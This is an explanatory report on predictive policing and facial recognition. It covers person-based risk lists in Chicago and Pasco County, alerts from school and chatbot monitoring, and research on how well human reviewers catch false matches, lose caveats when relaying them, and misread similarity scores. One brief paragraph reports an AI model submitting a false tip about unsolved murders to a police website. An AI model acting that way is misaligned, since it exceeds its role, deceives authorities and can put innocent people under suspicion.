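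RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) warned that the statistics Chicago's police were promoting hid how far the police were from preventing crime. The police claimed that three in four shooting victims were on the list. But 79% of the homicide victims in the earlier study already had a criminal history, so a list of everybody with an arrest record would have done about as well.

By July 2018 the Chicago police's list had risk scores for nearly 400,000 people, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even if the arrest was for a minor offence and never led to a conviction, but someone who had been shot and never arrested did not. The police went almost two and a half years without updating the scores, so a person who stayed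 out of trouble during that time kept the same score.

All sworn officers could look up the scores, and from 2015 the police mentioned them in arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. Few officers had training in what the scores meant. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed gang members in police records. An officer who shared the commander's impression would approach most people on the list with the wrong idea of who they were. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

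### Robert McDaniel

Robert McDaniel was one of the first people on the list. According to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), two police officers and several other people came to his grandmother's house in the Austin neighbourhood in mid-2013. His record consisted of arrests for marijuana offences and street gambling. The visitors told him that an algorithm had predicted he would be involved in a shooting, but could not determine whether he would fire the gun or be shot. A social worker offered help with finding a job, and the police warned that they would be watching him.

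McDaniel says officers then began hanging around the shop where he worked, and eventually charged him with possessing a small amount of marijuana that they found in its safe. Neighbours had seen the police visit him and leave without arresting him, and some concluded that he was an informant. A documentary crew who came to film him made the suspicion worse. He says men from the neighbourhood shot him in the knee because of this suspicion, and in August 2020 two gunmen shot him again in an alley. The Verge couldn't find a police record of the first shooting because McDaniel couldn't remember the date, but a surveillance video shows the second.

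McDaniel's case technically counts as a success for the algorithm, because it predicted that he would be in a shooting and he was shot. He believes the prediction caused the shooting. Nobody can establish what would have happened without the visit, and the first year's data show no general rise in shootings of people on the list. But a study of 426 people could easily miss a small number of such cases, and fewer than 5% of those people lived in the one district that was making formal visits. Regardless of whether it led to the shooting, the visit was poorly designed, because it combined an offer of help with a threat, on the doorstep, in a neighbourhood where talking to the police could be dangerous.

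### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used its list far more aggressively, repeatedly sending deputies to the homes of people it called "prolific offenders". It chose them by scoring their criminal histories, and many were under 18. The office also marked school pupils as "at risk". Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students* reports that one D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or having been the victim of certain crimes could be enough.

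Robert Jones told FOX 13 News that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). They arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones himself six times, once over long grass and once over the numbers on his house. Darlene Deegan, whose son was addicted to opioids, received three years of visits and $3,000 in fines for minor code violations, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

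Here the feedback loop affects a family. Almost any household would receive citations if deputies inspected it hundreds of times, and each new arrest lengthens the criminal history that put the person on the list.

The sheriff's office was making a forecast when it used people's criminal histories to choose whom to visit, because it had no particular crime to investigate. But when four residents sued in 2021, it told Insurance Journal (2021) that the programme relied on those histories and did not focus on future crimes. The office's internal messages also make it hard to see the visits as a service to the community. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes one, obtained by the plaintiffs' lawyers, in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

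The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before trial. He admitted that the visits had gone beyond what the Fourth Amendment allows an officer at someone's door, and had violated the plaintiffs' rights to family association and due process. He also promised never to restart the programme, and a federal court can enforce that promise. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on whether similar programmes elsewhere are lawful.

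### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early American forecasting products are gone, but forecasting continues. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-planning product, though SoundThinking says it didn't buy Geolitica's prediction code. It had already bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018.

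Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*, reports that US Border Patrol units analyse financial records and other data to choose people, whom local police then pull over. The drivers are not suspects in any particular crime. If the officers find nothing, they can't tell whether the analysis was wrong or they picked the wrong day, so the search gives them little reason to leave the driver alone in future. A driver who thinks they were stopped for a broken tail light has no reason to complain about the analysis.

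British police are expanding their use of forecasts. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that almost three quarters of UK forces had used some form of crime prediction, more often for places than for people. In August 2025 the government announced plans for an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030. *Policing and AI*, a page from the UK research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists hot-spot prediction among the police pilots already under way. Hutchinson's *Fighting crime with code* (2026) reports that Bedfordshire Police also uses AI to prevent domestic abuse and child exploitation. Those crimes mostly happen out of sight, so a hot-spot map based on street crime is of little help, and a force that wants to prevent them will need some way of choosing people or households. Its officers will then face the same question as officers in Chicago, which is what to do when they knock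 on the door.

### Warnings drawn from what people write

Some police alerts now begin with a message that someone typed. These alerts fall between detection and prediction, because the words are there to read but whether the writer means them has to be predicted.

Many American schools use software such as Gaggle to search pupils' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such alert led to the arrest of a thirteen-year-old girl in Tennessee who, in a chat with friends, had made an offensive joke about killing people. She spent a night in jail. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials judged almost two thirds of about 1,200 alerts over ten months to be non-issues. That rate may be tolerable if a counsellor reads the alert and talks to the pupil. It is much worse if the first person to respond is a police officer who doesn't know the pupil or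 the context of the message.

Chatbot companies face the same choice with far more users. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that they may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the shooter's account but decided that the conversations didn't justify telling the police. Cases like that put pressure on companies to report more, but most of the additional reports would concern people who were venting or writing fiction. Officers who visited them and found nothing often wouldn't know whether they had prevented an attack or frightened someone who had never planned one.

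An AI model can also contact the police itself. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to reports that October by Anthropic and Fortune.

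## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Companies, schools and police forces tend to answer worries about false alerts by saying that a person checks each alert before anyone acts on it. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers correctly judged that a bag of chips was not a gun. But a bag of chips is fairly easy to tell from a gun once someone looks closely, and two strangers with similar faces are much harder to tell apart. Most research on reviewers concerns faces, so its results may not apply to people who review gun images or recordings of bangs.

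### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists who studied pilots divided automation bias into two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, someone acts on a wrong message from the machine although other evidence contradicts it, as when an officer arrests a man over a false match with the man's genuine passport in hand. In an *error of omission*, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a guard overlooks a pistol on a school camera because the software raised no alert.

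The best-known experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only the instruments did much better, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

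*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared how people responded to the same events with and without a computer aid. The aid caused errors of omission that people didn't make without it, so general laziness can't explain them. It also modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly. An imperfect aid can therefore help most of the time and still make people worse at handling its failures.

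In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. That is fairly good news for police alerts, because a reviewer sees only what the software has flagged, and the main danger is approving a false alert. But the pilots had instruments that plainly showed the right answer, while a reviewer with two photographs has nothing comparable to check against.

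### Mistakes that are simply hard to see

Some false matches would fool a reviewer even if the reviewer didn't know that software had suggested them. Edakoth and colleagues measured how many in a 2026 study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. They ran four commercial algorithms on good photographs of about 2,090 people to find pairs of different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match. They grouped these false matches by the strictest threshold each would pass and took the highest-scoring ones from each group.

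801 untrained volunteers each judged twelve pairs, nine of them false matches and three of them true. They had no time limit and were not told the algorithm's decisions. They approved 67% of the true pairs. The share of false pairs they approved depended on how similar the algorithm had rated the two people.

| Rate of false matches at the algorithm's setting | False pairs approved | Approval multiplies the odds of a true match by | Rejection divides them by |
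|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The third column is a likelihood ratio. If reviewers approve 67% of true pairs and 8.5% of false ones, approval is 67 ÷ 8.5, or 7.9, times as likely when the match is true. At the strictest setting the ratio is 67 ÷ 21, or 3.2. (The middle row's 10% follows from the study's published statistics.)

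A factor of 3.2 is useful but far from enough to identify someone. In the earlier search of 8 million faces, where each candidate had an 11% chance of being the culprit, approval by one of these volunteers would raise that chance only to about 29%. Edakoth and colleagues expect untrained people to do even worse on the look-alikes that pass such a strict setting.

Loosening the threshold would make the reviewer's job easier, but it would be far less safe overall. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. At a setting of 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would approve almost 90 of them. At 1 in 100,000, it produces ten, and they would approve two or three. Most of the safety comes from the threshold, and the reviewer adds less than tests on easy pairs might lead people to expect.

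How often reviewers catch mistakes also depends on the algorithm. At the strictest setting, the published statistics imply that volunteers approved about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% of those from another, although all four were similarly accurate. A police force that compares products only by their error rates could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its staff are least able to catch.

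The study has several limits, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. The photographs were sharp and frontal, which made the task easier than judging a still from a shop's ceiling camera. But the researchers chose the hardest false pairs at each setting, and the true pairs that the algorithms had scored lowest. There were only 39 different pairs. Because three quarters of the pairs were false, volunteers may also have become readier to answer "different" than someone reviewing real alerts would be. Volunteers judged one pair at a time, whereas a detective usually gets a list.

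### Eight faces instead of one

Choosing a face from a list is harder. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) copied the task of Australian passport staff who look for people applying under a false name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces. Half the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only strangers. Reviewers had 18 seconds to choose a face or say that the person wasn't there.

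Students got 48% of the lists right, and so did passport officers who used the software in their daily work. The officers' years of experience made no difference. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when staff suspect fraud, got 69% right. They missed the applicant about as often as the others but were much less likely to pick a stranger.

The researchers shuffled the eight faces and showed no scores, so deference to a ranking can't explain the errors. Ageing explains some of them, since the two photographs of an adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But reviewers also did badly on the lists that contained only strangers, where ageing doesn't matter. White and colleagues attribute this to the close look-alikes that such a large search finds.

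### What the machine's verdict adds

In practice, a reviewer usually knows what the software concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much this matters. They gave volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another person. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels were shown one label and the other half were shown the opposite.

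| Label | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Same person | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| Different people | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

Volunteers accepted about a third more false pairs when they saw a "same person" label than when they saw no label. They seemed to need less resemblance before they would say "same", though their ability to tell faces apart didn't measurably decline. It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's. A colleague's remark that "this looks like him" may therefore do as much harm as a machine's score.

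The software sends reviewers only the pairs it classifies as matches, so every alert in effect arrives with the "same person" label. The estimate of 21% for the hardest false pairs in Edakoth and colleagues' study may therefore be too low for reviewers who know they are looking at an alert. However, the label added only six percentage points in one experiment, while moving from the easiest to the hardest false matches added more than twelve in the other. The comparison is rough because the studies used different faces, but the difficulty of the pairs appears to be at least as large a problem as deference to the label.

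Other studies mostly support the finding that labels sway people. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had already found that wrong labels on the screen lowered accuracy in three experiments. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces in the photographs were masked. This is what one would expect if people rely more on the algorithm when they can't see much of a face, and it matters for searches like the one that led police to Christopher Gatlin, in which the attacker wore a mask.

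People don't always follow the machine, even when it is more accurate than they are. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 volunteers pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The volunteers answered alone, then saw the answer of a system they knew was right 92% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, still well below the 92% they would have scored by copying the system every time.

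The published counts imply that when a volunteer's first answer was wrong and the system was right, the volunteer switched only about half the time. When the system was wrong, some volunteers abandoned a correct answer because of its verdict. Those who had been guessing switched on 33% of these pairs, and those who had been "definitely" sure switched on 7%. The volunteers could not look at the faces again after seeing the verdict, but a reviewer at a desk normally can.

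Trust in the system makes reviewers less likely to reject true matches but more likely to accept false ones. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people who trusted the system more gained more accuracy from it. This is almost inevitable with a good system, because agreeing with it more often means being right more often. But someone who agreed every time would catch no false alerts. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer whose purpose is to catch the system's mistakes. The police need to know what share of false matches reviewers stop and how many true matches they wrongly reject.

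### Scores, criminal records and the order of the list

Many systems also show a similarity score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him. About three quarters of participants picked one of the three candidates.

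In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having a record of similar crimes, one as having been in prison when the crime took place, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Among participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the record. Another 26% chose the man who couldn't have done it because he was in prison, although many of them had probably read the description carelessly. This suggests that knowing about a candidate's past may be more dangerous than seeing a number. However, the first task used only white men's faces and the second only Black men's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of race. A search of custody photographs gives the reviewer a similar but weaker hint, since every candidate has been in custody before.

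In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) modelled their experiment on the system Italy's police use, which always returns fifty faces. They too found that showing similarity percentages had no clear overall effect on people's choices. The layout mattered more. When the right person was not on the list, people wrongly picked someone from 28% of the lists if they saw many faces at once, and from about 40% if they saw the faces one at a time or in fours.

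That result conflicts with Stewart and Kukucka's advice to show candidates one at a time, which they took from research on eyewitness lineups. Neither side has strong evidence yet. Naser and colleagues had only twenty people in each condition and asked them to memorise the face first, which detectives don't have to do. A police force could settle the question for its own software by testing both layouts on candidate lists where it already knows the right answer.

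The order of search results can influence even professional fingerprint examiners. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print appeared first and more often declared it a match.

### When mistakes become rare

Better software also makes the remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch, because people who rarely see an error become less likely to notice one. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

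Mueller and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces matched, with help from a real face recognition system. A tenth of the pairs were mismatches. The system got every pair right, and the researchers told volunteers it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar faces, but no volunteer got every pair right. Volunteers who saw only the system's verdict were more inclined to answer "match", and more overconfident about difficult pairs, than those who saw its similarity scores. So a score may make a reviewer more cautious than a bare yes or no, at least if someone has explained what the score means.

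In London, roughly one live alert in 200 is false, so officers see far fewer errors than these volunteers did and could work many shifts without seeing one. Laboratory tests, where errors are common, probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch on such shifts. More accurate software is still better, because a handful of missed errors does less harm than hundreds that reviewers catch.

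### Police officers as reviewers

The most detailed observations of police reviewing live alerts are several years old. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2018 and 2019, both in the control room and on the street. In their 2019 report, they analysed 42 matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and tried to act on the other 26, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

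A rough estimate of what the reviewers contributed leaves out the four people who got away and assumes that all 16 rejected matches were false. On that basis, the software produced 30 false matches and eight correct ones, and the officers let through 14 of the false ones, or 47%. Their review raised the share of correct matches from 21% to 36%, which multiplies the odds that a match was correct by only about 2.1. If some of the rejected matches were correct, the reviewers did worse than that.

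The police approved more than twice the share of false matches that Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did on the hardest pairs. Faces are harder to compare on the street, and the numbers are small, but Fussey and Murray also described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat a match as a reason to stop someone instead of as something to check. The software has improved enormously since the trials, so they are little guide to how many people London's police wrongly stop today. They are better evidence of how officers respond to an alert.

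An experiment with 124 Dutch police officers points to a different weakness. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen reported in 2023 that officers trusted and followed an AI system's recommendation when it agreed with their own professional judgment, and that explaining the recommendation made no difference. This is partly reassuring because it shows that officers don't follow a computer blindly and may well reject an alert they think is wrong.

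Review works best when the officer already disagrees with the machine. Facial recognition makes such disagreement unlikely, because the officer is judging the same resemblance that the software found. An officer who expects a certain kind of person to be a criminal may also be quick to dismiss alerts about everybody else. The review would then add the officer's prejudices to the software's errors while appearing to correct those errors.

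### Better reviewers and independent judgments

Choosing the right people makes a large difference. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the passport candidate lists to seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. They got 76% right, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. On a test with photograph pairs that also showed people's bodies, the scores were 97%, 90% and 82%, in the same order. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance because both groups were small.

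In White and colleagues' candidate-list experiment, individual passport staff scored anywhere from 20% to 85%, and their scores were unrelated to how long they had been in the job. A short test would therefore be a better way to choose reviewers than seniority. Training might also help, but studies of existing courses have found small and inconsistent benefits, and many police users have had no training. According to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

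Even the experts get about a quarter to a third of the candidate lists wrong, so ability alone isn't enough. Having reviewers work more independently of the algorithm can also help. Hua and colleagues note earlier research in which people and algorithms judged faces separately and a formula combined their answers. The combined answers were better than either alone, whereas people who see the algorithm's verdict first generally do worse than the algorithm.

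Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a second qualified reviewer check every match without knowing what the first decided. This removes the influence of the first opinion, but both reviewers may still make the same mistake about a very close look-alike.

Independent review is difficult to arrange for live alerts, because a reviewer who receives a pair of faces knows that the system flagged it as a possible match. Supervisors could mix in pairs for which they already know the answer, including look-alikes that the system correctly rejected. Reviewers could then no longer assume that each pair was a match, and they would see mismatches often enough to stay alert to them. Supervisors could also measure how many false matches each reviewer accepts. Reviewers would spend some time on these test pairs, but a control room can probably spare that time more easily than an officer chasing someone on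 foot.

### Does a human check make a system acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Many allow a government to use an algorithm for serious decisions if a person oversees it. Washington State, for example, permits certain uses of facial recognition if important decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight required.

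Green argues that required human checks often fail to protect anyone, because most research suggests that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Requiring a check also creates "a false sense of security" that lets agencies adopt faulty systems they would otherwise have to justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame whoever approved the result. Thames Valley Police defended Alvi Choudhury's arrest by saying that officers had made their own visual assessment, which shows that a human check can be useful to an institution even when it has failed.

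The evidence on faces supports the second step more firmly than the first. Untrained volunteers rejected about four in five of the hardest false matches that Edakoth and colleagues showed them. If a system produces fifty false alerts a year, it matters whether all fifty lead to a stop or, at that rate, only about ten. Abolishing human review because it is imperfect would be a serious mistake, and Green doesn't propose that.

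Green proposes instead that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, with evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. This would rightly shift the burden of proof to the agency. A police force that says "an officer always decides" is making a claim about how well its officers decide, and it can measure that.

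The main objection is that the approval process could be slow and turn into paperwork of its own. A council may be no better at judging an error rate than an officer is at comparing faces. But an agency would at least have to produce the error rate, and outsiders could then challenge it.

### When the reviewer is also the responder

On the street there may be no separate reviewer. When London's live cameras produce an alert, officers nearby receive the two pictures on a handheld device and decide whether to stop the person. Unlike someone at a desk, they can see the person's height and build, ask for a name and look at documents. But they have only moments to decide before the person walks away, and once they stop someone, they have already acted on the alert.

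Comparing a face with a photograph is hard even when the person is present. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), trained passport officers compared live people with photographs on identity cards and accepted 14% of the cards that showed someone else. Officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and an officer may have let someone go for reasons unrelated to their face. But the figure gives little support to the idea that officers notice most errors before approaching anyone.

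Questioning someone after a stop is probably a better safeguard than the glance before it, if the answers can change the officer's mind. Shaun Thompson, who volunteers to keep young people away from knife crime, was returning from a shift in February 2024 when police stopped him near London Bridge because of a false match. He told the BBC that he showed them identification, but they kept asking for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. They let him go after twenty to thirty minutes. A second officer who hadn't seen the alert might have accepted his identification much sooner.

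US immigration agents combine the roles even more completely. Since spring 2025 they have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches government databases for a photographed face and returns a possible name and immigration details. The same agent chooses whom to scan, takes the picture, judges the match and decides whether to detain the person.

In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's public list of its AI systems showed the app as in use and named NEC, the company behind London's software, as the supplier. Illinois sued the department that month and said in its complaint that there had been over 100,000 scans in the field. According to 404 Media, the news site that revealed the app, it can search some 200 million images, more than ten thousand times the size of a London watchlist. In the laboratory result described earlier, NEC's algorithm wrongly matched about one pair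 of strangers in a billion. At that setting, a search of 200 million faces for someone who wasn't among them would return a wrong person nearly one time in five. The department may use a stricter setting or search fewer images, but a phone picture taken on a street is likely to be worse than the photographs in the test.

The agent's judgment therefore matters a great deal, but the agency seems to have discouraged agents from using it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media in October 2025 that officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By Thompson's account, they said an agent could disregard even a birth certificate if the app indicated the person was not a citizen. An agent who follows that policy makes an error of commission whenever the app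 is wrong and the certificate is genuine. The agent may make that error because of the instructions rather than a bias towards the machine.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported that agents had twice scanned a woman they had detained in Oregon, and that the app had returned two different names, both wrong. Because the names differed, the agents could have worked out that at least one was wrong without any skill at comparing faces. A second scan takes only a few seconds, so agents could make it routine and treat any disagreement as a reason to stop relying on the app. Getting the same name twice would prove much less, because the app could return the same look-alike both times.

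## What happens to uncertainty as an alert is passed on?

By the time Jason Killinger was in handcuffs in Reno, a casino's facial recognition match was being treated as a certainty. The casino, the Peppermill, told police that its software had "positively identified" him as a man the casino had barred for sleeping there, according to Killinger's *Complaint* (2026). Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes the body camera recording, in which Officer Richard Jager concedes that Killinger could "have a doppelgänger running around" but then says of the software, "it says it's a 100% match."

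Facial recognition software can't establish with certainty that two photographs show the same person. The 100% was presumably a similarity score, or a casino employee's description of one. The Washington Post found the same phrase in a police report about an uncorroborated result. In another report, police wrote that they had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. In St. Louis, where detectives built the case against Christopher Gatlin on a match, the city's own policy called such results "nonscientific".

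### How a lead becomes an identification

In the case against Robert Dillon, the phrase "93% match" went from a sergeant's email into Scott O'Connell's notes and then into the warrant application. The ACLU's complaint alleges that the email didn't warn that the result was only a lead, although O'Connell's own department had a written policy calling such results "strictly investigative leads".

O'Connell also wrote that the restaurant manager had picked out "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge would naturally have read this as two independent identifications, but the police had built the lineup around the facial recognition match.

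Other police records show similar changes. The Jacksonville example below comes from the same complaint, the Detroit one from Techdirt's *Detroit PD Detective Sued For His (Second) Bogus Arrest* (2021), and the Louisiana one from the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Black plaintiffs over misidentification by facial recognition grow* (2023). The ACLU quotes the Indiana warrant in a separate document.

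| Case | What the police had | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Willie Allen Lynch, Jacksonville | A result with a low confidence level | An analyst's assertion that he was the likely perpetrator |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | A result with a bold printed warning | A warrant request without the warning |
| Randal Quran Reid, Louisiana | A Clearview match | Advice from a "credible source" |
| Unnamed woman, Indiana | A Clearview match | A claim that the software was used "to positively identify" her |

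The Louisiana wording is the most misleading, because most readers would take a "credible source" to be a person who knew something about the theft. Reid's case ended in a $200,000 settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

Cleveland detectives investigating a fatal shooting in February 2024 sent pictures of a man to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for him with Clearview, a facial recognition tool. The centre's report told them to treat the result as a lead and verify it independently. Detective Michael Legg then told a judge in a sworn statement that police had "received an identification". The Ohio appeals court opinion in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) quotes both documents.

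But the report's disclaimer also barred police from using the result in "any court filing". A detective who took that literally couldn't tell the judge about the search, so couldn't pass on the warning either. The rule was presumably meant to keep weak evidence out of court, but it gave police a reason to hide where their evidence came from.

The word "identification" also made it unclear what the search could establish. A shop's camera took the pictures six days after the shooting, so a correct match would show only who had visited the shop. Detectives connected that man to the gunman by his build, hairstyle, clothing and walk. Legg explained this to the judge, and police had more evidence than in Dillon's case. Whether the wording misled the judge is still in dispute. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) summarises a further brief that the defence side filed in April 2026.

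Warnings about uncertainty can get lost as an alert is passed on, even when everyone is honest. People shorten messages when they relay them, and they tend to keep the part that the next person can act on. An officer can act on a name or an address more easily than on "the picture was dark". Suppose four people relay a result in turn, and each always passes on the name but includes the warning only 80% of the time. The warning then reaches the final recipient about 41% of the time, and when it doesn't, that person usually can't tell that anything is missing. At Kenwood, patrol officers were responding to what Baltimore County Public Schools called a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. That description gave no sign that reviewers had cancelled the alert behind it.

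### What a similarity score leaves out

Even if the judge in Dillon's case had received every caveat, the figure of 93% would have been hard to interpret, because a similarity score isn't necessarily the probability that a match is correct. Products express similarity on different scales, such as a percentage or a number up to 1,000. A vendor could square every score on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any candidate list. A score of 0.93 would then become 0.86, although the evidence would be the same.

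A score also needs to account for how common a face's features are. Two photographs may look alike because they show the same person or two people with very ordinary faces. Sharing an unusual scar is much stronger evidence than sharing short brown hair. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, tested several types of score on simulated populations in which the true strength of the evidence was known. Scores that measured only similarity were inadequate, and a valid method also had to measure *typicality* (how common the features are in the relevant population).

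### Testing stated confidence

Software can give a real probability if somebody checks its numbers against what happened. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches actual frequency, so alerts marked 80% are right 80% of the time. To test calibration, a police force would collect past alerts, find out which were right, and group them by stated confidence. The results might look like these invented ones.

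| Stated confidence | Alerts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 80% | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% |

This system is overconfident at every level. A common summary takes the gap between stated confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps according to how many alerts each group contains:

calibration error = Σ (alerts in group / all alerts) × |share right − stated confidence|

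Here the error is 24 percentage points. The scores are still useful, because alerts with higher scores are more often correct, and the force could relabel "80%" as "50%". A system that scored all 1,000 alerts at 51% would have no calibration error, since 510 were correct, but its scores would not help in deciding which alerts to check first.

The hard part of testing calibration is finding out which alerts were right. New York's police couldn't determine whether 771 of 940 gunshot alerts were shootings, and leaving those out could badly distort the results. Small groups of alerts also give unreliable results. If a force has only twenty alerts marked 80% likely to be right, anything from 12 to 19 correct ones would be consistent with perfect calibration.

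### How 80% becomes 4%

A well-calibrated system can become badly calibrated when police move it somewhere else. Suppose a vendor tests a gun detector on pictures, half of which show guns, and finds that alerts marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Such an alert raises the odds of a gun from 1:1 to 4:1, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 4.

A school then installs the detector where only 1 in 100 of the objects it examines is a gun. The odds before an alert are 1 to 99, and the same score raises them to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. The screen still says 80%. In general,

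new odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds in the new place / base-rate odds in the test)

The students' lawyers say that the Kenwood alert gave a "90% probability" of a gun. If that figure came from a test in which half the objects were guns, a gun was 9 times as likely as a harmless object to produce such a picture (a likelihood ratio of 9). On a campus where one examined object in 1,000 was a gun, the same picture would mean a probability of about 0.9%. For 90% to be accurate there, a gun would have to be about 9,000 times as likely as a harmless object to produce the picture.

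The formula assumes that guns and harmless objects receive the same range of scores in the new place as in the test. Bad lighting or a different camera can change those scores, so the likelihood ratio needs checking too. The base rate can also change from one night to the next in the same place. On the Fourth of July, a bang that sounds exactly like last week's gunshot is more likely to be a firework.

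Recalibrating with local results would solve most of this, but a school may go years without a real gun to include in the test. It is more practical to measure the likelihood ratio where examples are plentiful and estimate the base rate locally.

### Likelihood ratios for faces

Forensic scientists separate the two for a similar reason. A face comparison expert judges only the likelihood ratio. *From understanding to justifying* explains that the alternative hypothesis in this ratio is that the images show two different people from the relevant population. A detective or court then combines the ratio with the other information in the case.

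If any of 100,000 local people could be the culprit and there is no other evidence, a suspect is probably innocent even with a correct likelihood ratio of 1,000.

The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes a shift from conclusions such as "it is a match" towards likelihood ratios. However, most examiners still compare faces by eye and have no data from which to calculate a ratio, so they choose a phrase from a scale. Some scales assign ranges of ratios to the phrases, such as 1,000 to 10,000 for "strong support".

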